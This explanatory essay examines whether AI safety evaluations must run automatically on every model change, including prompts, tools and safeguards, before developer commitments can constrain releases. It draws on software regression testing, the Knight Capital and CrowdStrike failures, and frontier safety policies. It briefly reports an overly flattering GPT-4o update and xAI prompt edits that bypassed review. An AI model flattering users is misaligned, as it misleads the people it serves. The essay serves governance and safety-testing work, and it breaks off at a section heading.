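# Whether Safety Evaluations Must Run Automatically on Every Model Change to Constrain Deployment

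## How a written safety commitment reaches a release decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has promised in a published policy to test its models for dangerous capabilities. On 16 April 2026 it added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more.

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Editing it changes what users get without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that coding quality fell after one such edit and that the company removed the added line four days later. The harm was slight, but an edit that weakened the model's refusals could be released the same way, and it is unclear whether the promise to test would apply to it.

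Since 2023, some AI developers have publicly promised to test their models for severe risks and to hold back a release if the results are bad enough. They also keep changing their systems after release, often without announcing it. Software engineers have long handled a related problem by automatically rerunning existing tests on every change and rejecting any change that fails. Whether safety tests must run the same way before a developer's promise can constrain what it ships depends a good deal on which changes and tests are involved and on what "constrain" means.

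### What changes, and how often

A model change is any alteration that can affect what a deployed AI system does. It may involve the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), system prompt, default settings, tools, or safeguards, or the software that serves it to users. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that governance rules apply mainly to the weights, while many changes after release happen in the system around them.

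The busier developers change their models' weights every month or two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, long the main model in ChatGPT, had five major updates in about a year, each with new post-training (the further training that shapes how a model responds). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* has four entries headed as updates to ChatGPT's "Instant" models between 10 February and 28 May 2026, though the entries don't always make clear whether the change came from new training or a new prompt. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek put ten documented releases behind one unchanged name, deepseek-chat, over nineteen months, so a customer who wrote that name into a program in 2024 got a succession of different models.

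Nobody outside the companies can count system prompt edits accurately. OpenAI logged one for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the frequency of edits only as "periodically", and for current models the company publishes a single version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) arranged the published versions as dated revisions in git, the tool that programmers use to track changes to code. His timeline makes the published edits easy to compare but does not show unpublished ones.

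Default settings can change even faster. On 10 January, 3 February and 4 February 2026, OpenAI adjusted how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. The last adjustment fixed an error in the January change, which had also unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting for 25 days.

Developers release new tools as ordinary product features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 10 September 2026 include a plugin that analyses a company's connected business data. An entry of 13 November 2026 in *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's product notes, introduces a wallet that lets ChatGPT pay for purchases the user has authorised. The wallet gives the system a new ability to act, whether or not the model's weights change.

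Safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers, and routers, which decide which model handles a conversation. In October 2025, for users who had chosen automatic or non-reasoning modes, OpenAI redirected conversations that showed signs of acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead of its reasoning models. It is unclear how often providers make such changes, because only two of the nine that Abraham and Bucknall scored flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

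Serving software is the only kind of change with anything like a measured rate, and even that rate mixes several causes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model). The researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word-fragment of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something has changed, whether weights, prompt, numerical precision or hardware. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but they counted only large jumps, so the true rate is probably higher. The rate ranged from zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 at the hosting company Fireworks. OpenAI's result suggests that a developer can keep a model fairly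 stable for programmers while it keeps altering the consumer product.

The software around a model can also change quickly. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to 2.1.116 on 20 April, an advance of fifteen version numbers in ten days. Most of those releases presumably didn't affect safety, but a rule that covers "every change" needs a way to identify the ones that do.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life cycle assumed in most testing, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. An evaluation then remains valid until the next discrete update. This describes the weights fairly well, but it fits less well when the system also includes the prompt, the tools and the router, which change while the weights stay frozen.

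### What the tests measure and what developers promise

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether its protections hold. Capability tests measure the most a model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Propensity tests check what it tends to do without being pushed, such as whether it deceives, flatters, or acts outside its instructions. In safeguard tests, the testers attack the protections, for example by disguising a forbidden request to see whether the classifier still catches it.

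A model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards are affected by different changes. A one-line prompt edit is unlikely to teach a model virology, but it can easily alter how readily the model agrees with a user. Replacing a classifier doesn't change the model's capabilities or propensities, but it may undo a safeguard. New post-training can affect all three.

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, when it tests, and what it does if a result crosses a threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The central promise is conditional. OpenAI, for instance, undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold for biology, meaning the model gives novices meaningful help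 in creating known threats, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. According to METR, capability thresholds, conditions for halting a deployment, and rules on when or how often to evaluate each appear in nine of the twelve policies. All twelve have some provision for accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party.

Developers wrote these policies mostly with capabilities in mind. Similarly, companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and "may additionally incorporate" what it tends to do. So the written commitments give the least coverage to a model's tendencies, which are mainly what developers change when they edit prompts and defaults, the edits they make most casually.

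### Regression testing

The practice that some would carry over from software is easiest to see in a small example.

1. An online shop's checkout charges a customer twice if she presses "pay" twice.
2. An engineer fixes the bug.
3. She adds a test that presses "pay" twice and fails unless the shop charges once.
4. Months later a colleague rewrites the payment page, and a server automatically runs every stored test, including hers.
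5. Her test fails, and the server refuses the colleague's change until it passes.

The returning bug is a regression, meaning that a change has made some property worse than it was in an earlier version. Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to find regressions. Continuous integration is the wider practice of merging small changes often and having a server test each one automatically. Because the tests ran automatically, the colleague in step 4 did not need to know that the bug had existed, and nobody had to decide whether the rewrite was important enough to test.

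Language models fit this pattern imperfectly because there is seldom one right output to check against. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for safer deployment, offers a workable substitute. The developer tests each update on a persistent regression set of stored requests and a fresh set that differs from it. For each request, the developer records whether the system answers, declines, escalates to a human, or authorises an action, then computes the share of requests whose outcome type changed from the old version to the new one. If 30 out of 1,000 stored requests change type, the drift is 0.03. This is not a failure rate, since some of the 30 may be improvements, but the comparison identifies which 30 the developer should read. A request that both versions answer counts as unchanged even if the new answer is dangerous, so the developer also needs to check the content separately.

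Companies that build products on another firm's model also face this problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that a provider may update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that its customers call. It proposes that customers run automatic checks against safety and performance standards, with a failed check blocking the new version until someone reviews it.

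### Tests that block and tests that inform

The server in step 5 can stop a release, which many safety evaluations cannot do. If a model fails a blocking evaluation, it isn't released unless someone with authority overrides the result. An advisory evaluation only informs the people who decide. OpenAI made this distinction in May 2025 when it explained how it reviews updates to ChatGPT. A candidate model goes through automated tests of usefulness, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and then a trial with a small number of users. Potentially frontier models are also tested for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests "more to track overall progress" than to stop a launch.

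OpenAI published that account after releasing an overly flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' unease. It promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release from then on, even when only proxy measurements or qualitative judgements are available. Before that change, OpenAI could have run its deception tests on every update without the results blocking any release.

A commitment constrains deployment if a release that would violate it goes out only when someone with authority has recorded an override. The record matters because an override is sometimes right, such as when the test is faulty or the update fixes a worse safety problem than it creates. The definition excludes a release that breaches the commitment without anyone having decided to allow it.

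Two incidents at xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, show that changes can reach users without review, even when a rule requires it. In February 2025 an employee changed Grok's system prompt so that it ignored sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported a co-founder's statement that the employee did this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Three months later someone changed the prompt again to dictate a response on a political topic. By then xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but the company acknowledged in a statement carried by VentureBeat that the change had circumvented it.

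Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a safety commitment has constrained a release. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine providers publish quantitative safety results, but that none lets an external party confirm that the results came from the system now answering requests.

### Three factors

Suppose that a developer is about to ship a change that would do harm. For testing to stop it, the relevant test has to run on that change, the test has to detect the fault, and the detected fault has to block the release. Call the chances of these r, d and a, each taken on the condition that the step before it has succeeded. Then

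$$P(\text{harmful change stopped}) = r \times d \times a$$

Two cases with invented numbers show how the factors trade off. One developer runs a quick automated suite on every change (r = 1). The suite catches half of the faults (d = 0.5), and 80% of detected faults block the release (a = 0.8), so the developer stops 40% of harmful changes. Another developer uses a slower, more thorough evaluation that catches 90% of faults when it runs (d = 0.9), and detected faults block the release at the same rate (a = 0.8). This developer stops only 18% of harmful changes because the evaluation runs on just a quarter of them (r = 0.25).

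That result is sensitive to r, which is the share of harmful changes that get tested, not the share of all changes. If the second developer makes 100 changes, four of them harmful, and the 25 it picks for testing include three of the four, its r is 0.75 and it stops 0.54 of harmful changes, more than the developer that tests everything. The two developers stop the same share when r is about 0.56. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell in advance which changes are risky.

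Automation directly affects only r. A server can guarantee that a test runs, but it cannot make a weak test detect more harmful changes. It may also push developers towards tests that use little enough compute to run constantly, which could lower d. Running a test also doesn't settle who may approve a release that fails it. If a in the first case falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the developer stops 10% of harmful changes while still testing every one. A server that blocks failing releases by default does raise a, but only because someone has given it that power and has not kept an easy way to switch it off.

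The product omits false alarms, the harmless releases that a failed test holds up, which are a large part of the burden of testing. It also omits faults that a developer catches after release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The withdrawal limited the damage, but users had the faulty version until then.

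There are three main views on what a written safety commitment needs in order to affect a release decision. The first is that developers must run safety tests automatically on every change, because good tests and firm management can't make up for a change that goes untested. The second is that developers should test when a change is large enough to matter, and put the resources they save into evaluations thorough enough to find severe risks. The third is that developers must first settle who can stop a release, because otherwise a failed test provides information but doesn't block the release.

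## The case for running safety tests on every change

The argument for testing every change starts with how written rules fail in practice. A rule such as "evaluate again after a significant update" takes effect only if someone remembers it and judges the update significant. That judgment is hard to make in the week before a launch, when calling the update significant means a delay.

McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, illustrate the problem with an invented company whose testers manually check a new version of a model. The testers see that it does better at its main task, and they skip the tests with noisy input "because these take extra effort and they were run for the previous model version". The company deploys the model, which then performs badly in noisy surroundings. Nobody broke a rule, but the testers guessed wrong about which tests the change could affect.

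A server that runs the tests by default removes that guess and makes omissions visible. When people have to remember to run the tests, a missed test leaves no record, so nobody can tell later whether someone forgot it or chose to skip it. With the server, anyone who wants to ship without testing has to switch the tests off, and the system can log who did. If xAI could only have released prompt changes through a server that required review, the person who circumvented the review would have had to disable the server first. Whether this would have stopped anyone depends on how many people could disable it.

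McGregor and Hostetler point out that if a company checks its requirements only at delivery and a check fails, it must either wait months for a corrected system or deploy the faulty one. A company that tests each change finds the fault while the change is a day old, its author still remembers it, and it is easy to revert. If that is right, testing every change makes a detected fault more likely to block a release, in addition to making the test more likely to run at all. This seems plausible because a launch is hard to stop once it has a date, though McGregor and Hostetler don't measure the effect.

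Supporters of testing every change also doubt that developers can reliably tell which changes are risky, since people would exempt a risky change if it looked harmless.

### Turning safety requirements into tests

Before a server can check a written policy automatically, someone has to translate the policy into tests. Vöst, of BMW, and Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, proposed a way to do this for cars in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe* (2016), when carmakers were starting to release software through automated pipelines. In a safety analysis, engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and work out what its software must never do. They might require, for instance, that the brakes never release while something is in the car's path. If developers change the software every week but the engineers revise the analysis only once a year, the tests soon stop matching the car's current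 software.

Vöst and Wagner propose treating the analysis like source code. Developers keep it in a central, version-controlled repository and update it as they write code. A tool generates test cases from it. Any change to the code or the analysis starts a new build, which automatically assembles the software for release and runs the safety tests. If a test fails, the build fails and the software doesn't ship.

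Generating the tests from a current analysis deals with a weakness of plain regression testing, which can find only the faults that somebody has already written a test for. Under this scheme, a developer who teaches the car to brake for cyclists must check which safety requirements her work affects, and update the analysis if necessary, before she can merge her code. Plain regression testing would have the same weakness with ChatGPT's payment wallet. A stored set of requests about weapons or self-harm doesn't test whether the assistant pays the wrong person, so a perfect score on that set after the wallet's release would give no information about the new risk.

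Vöst and Wagner presented their proposal as a hypothesis. No one had yet automated the whole path from a changed safety requirement to a test, and they had no trial to report. They also worried that developers without safety training might approve a change on a guess, and that managers might trust a passing build so much that they dropped the full safety analysis. They therefore insisted that testing every build could not replace periodic full re-evaluation.

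McGregor and Hostetler apply the idea to AI systems of all kinds. They want developers to express each requirement as a dataset and a measurement, and to verify requirements "automatically as a matter of course after every system modification". In one of their examples, a company defines fairness as statistically equivalent error rates across demographic groups, so it can measure those rates on every version. A rival checks only that its model doesn't take sensitive attributes as inputs, and misses that users' location, which the model does take, correlates with those attributes.

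Developers can also turn incidents into tests. During wildfires in Los Angeles, the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards empty roads, including some that were empty because they were on fire. The developer could save that day's traffic data, record the behaviour it wanted (avoid the area or warn the driver), and check that every later version behaves that way on the same data.

McGregor and Hostetler would also separate testers from builders. A verification team would keep the evaluation data from the engineers and could block a deployment. If a company merged this team with the product team, they expect the product team would dominate because it is closer to the revenue. If the company merged it with the engineers instead, they expect the requirements would drift towards whatever the system can already do.

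This is a position paper, and in each of its invented comparisons, the company that follows its advice does better. One of these stories also gives a reason not to rely on tests alone. A verification team tries to stop a product from shipping to 29 countries for which the company has no data, and management overrules the team. Better datasets would not have helped, because the team had already reached the right conclusion.

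The paper's boldest claim, that a system "not governed with data, is one that is not governed", goes too far. Before the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that measured flattery. A company that relied only on its datasets would have missed the best evidence it had.

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to language models in *AI Assurance*. They work at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, and write mainly for firms that build products on models rented from other companies. In their scheme, every change to code, model version or prompt starts an evaluation. They treat a prompt as a specification of behaviour, so a new model can break an unchanged prompt by interpreting it differently. A team that wants to change the model and prompts at once should first test the new model with the old prompts,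 or it won't know which change caused a regression.

| What starts the tests | What the team tests | What follows if results worsen |
|---|---|---|
| A daily schedule | All prompts, individually | The team flags prompts whose scores trend down by more than 5% over seven days |
| A new model version | All prompts, with every kind of test | Deployment stops until prompt-level results return to their baseline |
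| A prompt edit | The edited prompt and the prompts that depend on it | The edit needs an evaluation run before it merges |
| An incident in use | The affected prompt and the components before it | The team finds the test that should have caught it and adds the case |

The daily run exists because these firms cannot register a change that their supplier makes without telling them. The table's requirements for running tests are stricter than its requirements for acting on the results. It explicitly bars a new model version with poor results, but for a prompt edit it requires only that the evaluation be run.

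Badagi and colleagues would also run only some of their tests on every change. They arrange the tests in layers by cost. The cheap layers, which would run each time, check formats and interfaces without calling a model, then test individual prompts and safety filters against stored requests, including attacks. Tests of several models working together run less often, as does red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail in ways that nobody has listed, though an incident or a move to a new model can trigger both sooner. An evaluation of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would presumably belong with the expensive layers. So in its most worked-out version, "test every change" means a quick screen each time and a deeper examination at intervals or after certain events.

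### An automatic release check, step by step

The following example, with invented numbers, combines these proposals with ordinary software practice. A developer wants to shorten its assistant's answers by adding one line to the system prompt. The developer has a stored set of 400 requests from users in distress.

1. **The engineer registers the change.** She submits the new line to a repository, which records her name, the old prompt, the new prompt and the reason.
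2. **The server freezes the version to be shipped.** It assembles the whole system as users would get it, with the weights, prompt, default settings, tools, safeguards and serving software, and computes a short code that identifies this exact combination. Altering any part would alter the code.
3. **The server runs the tests.** It sends each of the 400 requests five times, because answers vary, and collects 2,000 answers. A second model grades them against written criteria, and people check a sample of the grades.
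4. **The server compares the results with a fixed threshold.** The developer requires at least 95% acceptable answers. The new version gives 1,930, or 96.5%, and passes.
5. **The server compares the results with the previous version.** The old prompt gave 1,976 acceptable answers, or 98.8%. The developer allows a fall of at most one percentage point, and this one is 2.3 points. Unacceptable answers have gone from 24 to 70.
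6. **The server blocks the release.** The engineer reads the failures and finds that the short answers leave out the telephone number of a crisis line. She exempts such conversations from the length limit and submits the edit again, which starts the process from the beginning.
7. **If someone overrides the block, the server records it.** A person with the authority to do so signs, gives a reason and sets a date by which the developer must fix the fault. The engineer who wrote the change cannot sign for herself.
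8. **The deployment system checks the code.** It accepts only the combination that passed or that has a signed override, and it confirms that every machine is running that combination.

The check needs to compare each new version with both a fixed threshold and the previous version. The fixed threshold alone would have allowed this edit, which produced nearly three times as many bad answers as before. Comparison with the previous version alone can miss a series of small losses that are each within the limit. If every change lowered the score by 0.9 points, each would pass that comparison, but the fixed threshold would stop the fifth.

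A developer that combines several measurements into one score also needs to make safety a mandatory condition. In an illustrative program by Badagi and colleagues, meeting the user's intent counts for 0.4 of the total, factual correctness counts for another 0.4, and the pass mark is 0.8. A dangerous answer can therefore reach the pass mark by being helpful and accurate, but the program rejects any answer that fails the safety condition, whatever its total.

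Step 8 depends on good records. Badagi and colleagues want a company to be able to retrieve, for any answer its system has given, the model version and configuration, the exact prompt, any documents the system looked up, and the latest test results for that prompt. They say the company has to design the system to record this information from the start, since logs collected afterwards won't contain it. A developer with such records could show an outsider that it had tested the version now in use.

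### What software experience shows

The broadest data on automated testing come from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, summarises the programme's first four years, using about 23,000 survey responses from some 2,000 organisations. Teams that were good at continuous delivery, a set of practices that includes reliable automated tests, reported that a smaller share of their changes failed. This correlation fits the case for testing every change, but the surveys don't show how much of it the tests cause. Respondents described their own teams, and the researchers did not assign teams to work with or without automated tests. A well-run team may write more tests and also ship fewer faults for other reasons.

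*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (2017), a Google paper by Atif Memon and colleagues, analysed the company's testing records and found that very few of its tests ever failed. It also reported that even with Google's computing power, the company could not run regression tests on each code change individually. The paper describes how a large company rations tests, but it had no comparison group of untested changes, so it does not show how many failures the tests prevented. It does suggest that "every change" is a looser standard in software than people outside the industry assume.

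Neither source covers the rare, severe failures that frontier safety policies address. Two well-documented software disasters are closer examples. They show in detail how a harmful change gets past the tests, but not how often testing works, because nobody investigates the releases that went well.

#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software lost more than $460 million, most of it through errors made in about 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

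The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which split a customer's large order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter stopped it when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone activated it.

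In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure for this system that required one to.

On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the switch turned on the old function on the eighth server. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market and made 4 million trades. From about 8 a.m. an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. During trading, technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, which turned on the old function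 there as well.

Two changes at Knight went untested, in different ways. The 2005 change is the best evidence in the case for testing every change. Someone moved a piece of code, which broke something elsewhere, and Knight did not retest. The SEC says that a written rule requiring a retest could have revealed the fault. But the retest would have had to cover a function that Knight had stopped using two years earlier, and a company might well delete the tests for a function it no longer uses.

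The 2012 failure was an installation failure. The new code worked on every server that had it, so tests of that code could have passed. Knight lacked a check, like step 8 above, that all eight servers were running what it meant to release. The SEC thought that "a simple double-check" by a second person could have averted the disaster, so this part of the case supports a written procedure at least as strongly as automation.

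Turning incidents into tests also has limits, as an earlier incident at Knight shows. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then added safeguards to that system and an item to a checklist. In the SEC's view, Knight reacted too narrowly because it prevented the exact problem from recurring but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A regression test written after an incident is also too narrow unless someone considers what else could fail in a similar way.

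#### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but had wide effects because so many large organisations use the product.

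CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. Changes to the program itself went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Changes to the detection rules, which told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, went through an automatic checker called the Content Validator, and CrowdStrike then published them without a staged rollout. The company classed these rules as configuration data, not code, and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

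CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch. A new type of rule, introduced that February, could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the program supplied only 20. The automated tests during development used a fixed set of 12 cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never had to look at it. A stress test in March passed for the same reason, and the first four sets of rules of this type caused no trouble in use.

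On 19 July CrowdStrike released the first rule that required a specific value in the 21st place. The Content Validator passed it because it was also written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 items. On customers' machines the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had received it had already crashed.

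CrowdStrike sorted its changes by kind and gave lighter tests to those that looked less like software, which is the part of the case most relevant to the debate about AI. An AI developer does much the same if it runs its full evaluations only on new weights and treats a system prompt or a new safety filter as configuration. In both cases, the configuration can determine what the whole product does.

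The CrowdStrike case suggests that automation alone is not enough. The company had an automatic check that ran on this change and could have blocked the release. The check missed the fault because it was built on the same false assumption as the rule it was checking. Four successful releases also made the check look more dependable than it was. The company later wrote that it had relied partly on "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", which is close to what Vöst and Wagner had feared about passing builds.

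CrowdStrike responded both by testing more and by limiting the harm from faults that tests miss. It now tests every new set of rules, whatever tests its type has passed before, as advocates of testing every change would have recommended. It also began to test each field with specific values. In addition, it introduced staged rollouts for detection rules, with a waiting period at each stage, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. These measures make sense only if one expects some faults to pass the tests. The July fault crashed machines almost as soon as it arrived, so a small first group would probably have exposed it. A model that has become slightly more willing to help with a dangerous request causes no crash to alert its developer, who would need to know what to look for.

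### Where the comparison with software weakens

In both disasters it was easy to say what the software should have done. A broker's software should stop buying once it has filled the order, and a security program should not crash the computer. Once somebody thinks to write a test for either failure, the test requires no judgement.

Ordinary software can check some properties of a language model, such as whether a filter blocks a listed phrase or an assistant asks before it makes a payment. Badagi and colleagues recommend such checks wherever the output has a fixed structure. Most safety requirements concern free text, though. If one version answers a question about a medicine's maximum dose with a figure and a warning, and the next version declines to answer, people can reasonably disagree about which is safer. A developer can use another model as a judge, with written criteria for one quality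 at a time, but the judge also makes mistakes and its verdicts vary. If a verdict blocks a release, the person who wants to ship therefore has grounds to dispute it.

Repeated testing also makes a model test less reliable sooner than it does most software tests. If an engineer changes the checkout page until the test for double charging passes, customers stop being charged twice. But if she adjusts a system prompt until the model handles 400 stored requests well, she may have improved little beyond its handling of those requests. McGregor and Hostetler warn that even comparing several models' scores on the same data moves a team towards this kind of overfitting, and a team that tests every change makes such comparisons constantly. They suggest that engineers work with a substitute set while the verification team keeps the real one hidden and limits what it reveals about the scores. That would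 help, although an engineer whose change fails a hidden test will want to know why, and each explanation reveals part of the test.

Scores on stored tests can also be a poor guide to performance in real use. McGregor and Hostetler cite a competition that Facebook launched in 2019 to detect manipulated videos. The leading entry was about 83% accurate on videos that Facebook had made for the competition, but only about 57% accurate on videos from real users, where it ranked 905th. The entry that did best on users' videos, at about 65%, had ranked fourth on Facebook's. Nobody had designed the users' videos to evade detection, whereas people who want dangerous help from a language model do try to evade its safeguards.

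Finally, a language model can give different answers to the same request. A software team can usually require every test to pass, because the same code gives the same result for the same input. Suppose an unchanged assistant responds acceptably 99% of the time to each of 200 requests, and the server sends each request once. The chance that all 200 answers are acceptable is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A rule that blocks a release after any failure would then stop about 87% of releases in which nothing had become worse, and the developer would soon stop following it.

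The developer therefore has to repeat its tests and set an acceptable failure rate, which a rule borrowed from software doesn't provide. Badagi and colleagues offer an illustrative scale that counts a request as a consistent pass if it passes at least 90% of its runs, and they advise teams to set thresholds according to risk. A 90% threshold may be fine for a question about a refund policy. But if a model refuses nine out of ten requests to explain how to make a nerve agent, a user who asks 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

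## The case for testing when a change is large enough to matter

Testing for the most severe risks takes more than running a stored set of requests. To learn whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a developer has to estimate the most help a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for tests at the highest-capability settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI may have to build that version separately, because the one it plans to release is trained to refuse.

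OpenAI divides this work by the resources each test needs. It runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that approximate a dangerous capability, on every model that the framework covers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and can ask for a "deep dive" before it makes a recommendation. Deep dives can include attacks by human experts, biology laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

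Even checking another team's safety argument takes a lot of expert time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total, on a single argument about one Google model. Reviewing each of GPT-4o's five major updates at that scale would have taken some 20 person-months, not counting any review of prompt edits.

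Most frontier safety policies address this scarcity with trigger points, conditions set in advance that require a new evaluation. Some changes therefore reach users without a full evaluation, so much depends on how the developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter.

### Compute and calendar triggers

The early policies measured the size of a change mainly by effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, a developer that switches to it and uses as much computation as before has doubled its effective compute. More effective compute had generally produced more capable models, and a developer could calculate it without running any safety tests.

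Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. That December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests after every doubling of effective compute and after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A hundredfold rise in effective compute would have triggered six rounds of tests under OpenAI's compute rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

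A compute trigger does not respond to a new system prompt, tool or safety filter, because none of these uses training compute. Testing every three months would eventually cover the altered system, but users could have had the change for most of that time. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities, so they could also easily miss a filter that had stopped working.

The calendar rule soon caused difficulty at Anthropic. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, the company reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, meaning their methods for drawing out a model's best performance, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several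 answers and keeping the best.

This is fair evidence that a tight schedule can lower the quality of a demanding test. It is also a case of a company doubling a time limit after missing it by three days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold compute trigger alongside the new six-month one.

### The rules in force in late 2026

Compute has since become a poorer guide to capability. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning, which let a model work through a problem at length before answering, could give models new capabilities with less training. The current policies mostly replace multiples of compute with words such as "significant" and "material", which can cover more kinds of change, but someone has to interpret them.

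#### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching ..." and whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

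Smaller updates count only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update before it can know that the increase was unexpected. The company also says that when a model is below its "High" threshold, it will ordinarily require no additional safety measures for versions it has fine-tuned, distilled (by training another model to imitate the original) or quantized (by storing the weights at lower precision). It makes an exception when it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

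That allowance no longer covers everything OpenAI makes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is above High. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, but it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

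The flattering GPT-4o update would probably have gone untested under this rule. OpenAI's framework tracks only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and flattery is not among them. The company has other safety tests, but a promise about capability thresholds does not oblige it to run them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promises to run a set of automated evaluations before deployment, and to carry out a new assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting a model's risks. The framework's examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a riskier use or integration,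 and a serious incident.

Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at trigger points such as the release of an updated model, so it could release an updated model without running them and still keep to the document. Every six months it also decides whether its most capable models need a new report. It makes an exception if their capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. A model whose capabilities haven't changed but which refuses less often could fall under the first exception unless OpenAI had already noticed the drop in refusals.

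OpenAI also uses stages of development as triggers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. Nobody has to estimate the size of a change to apply this rule. However, an edit to a system that is already public does not move it to a new stage.

#### Google DeepMind

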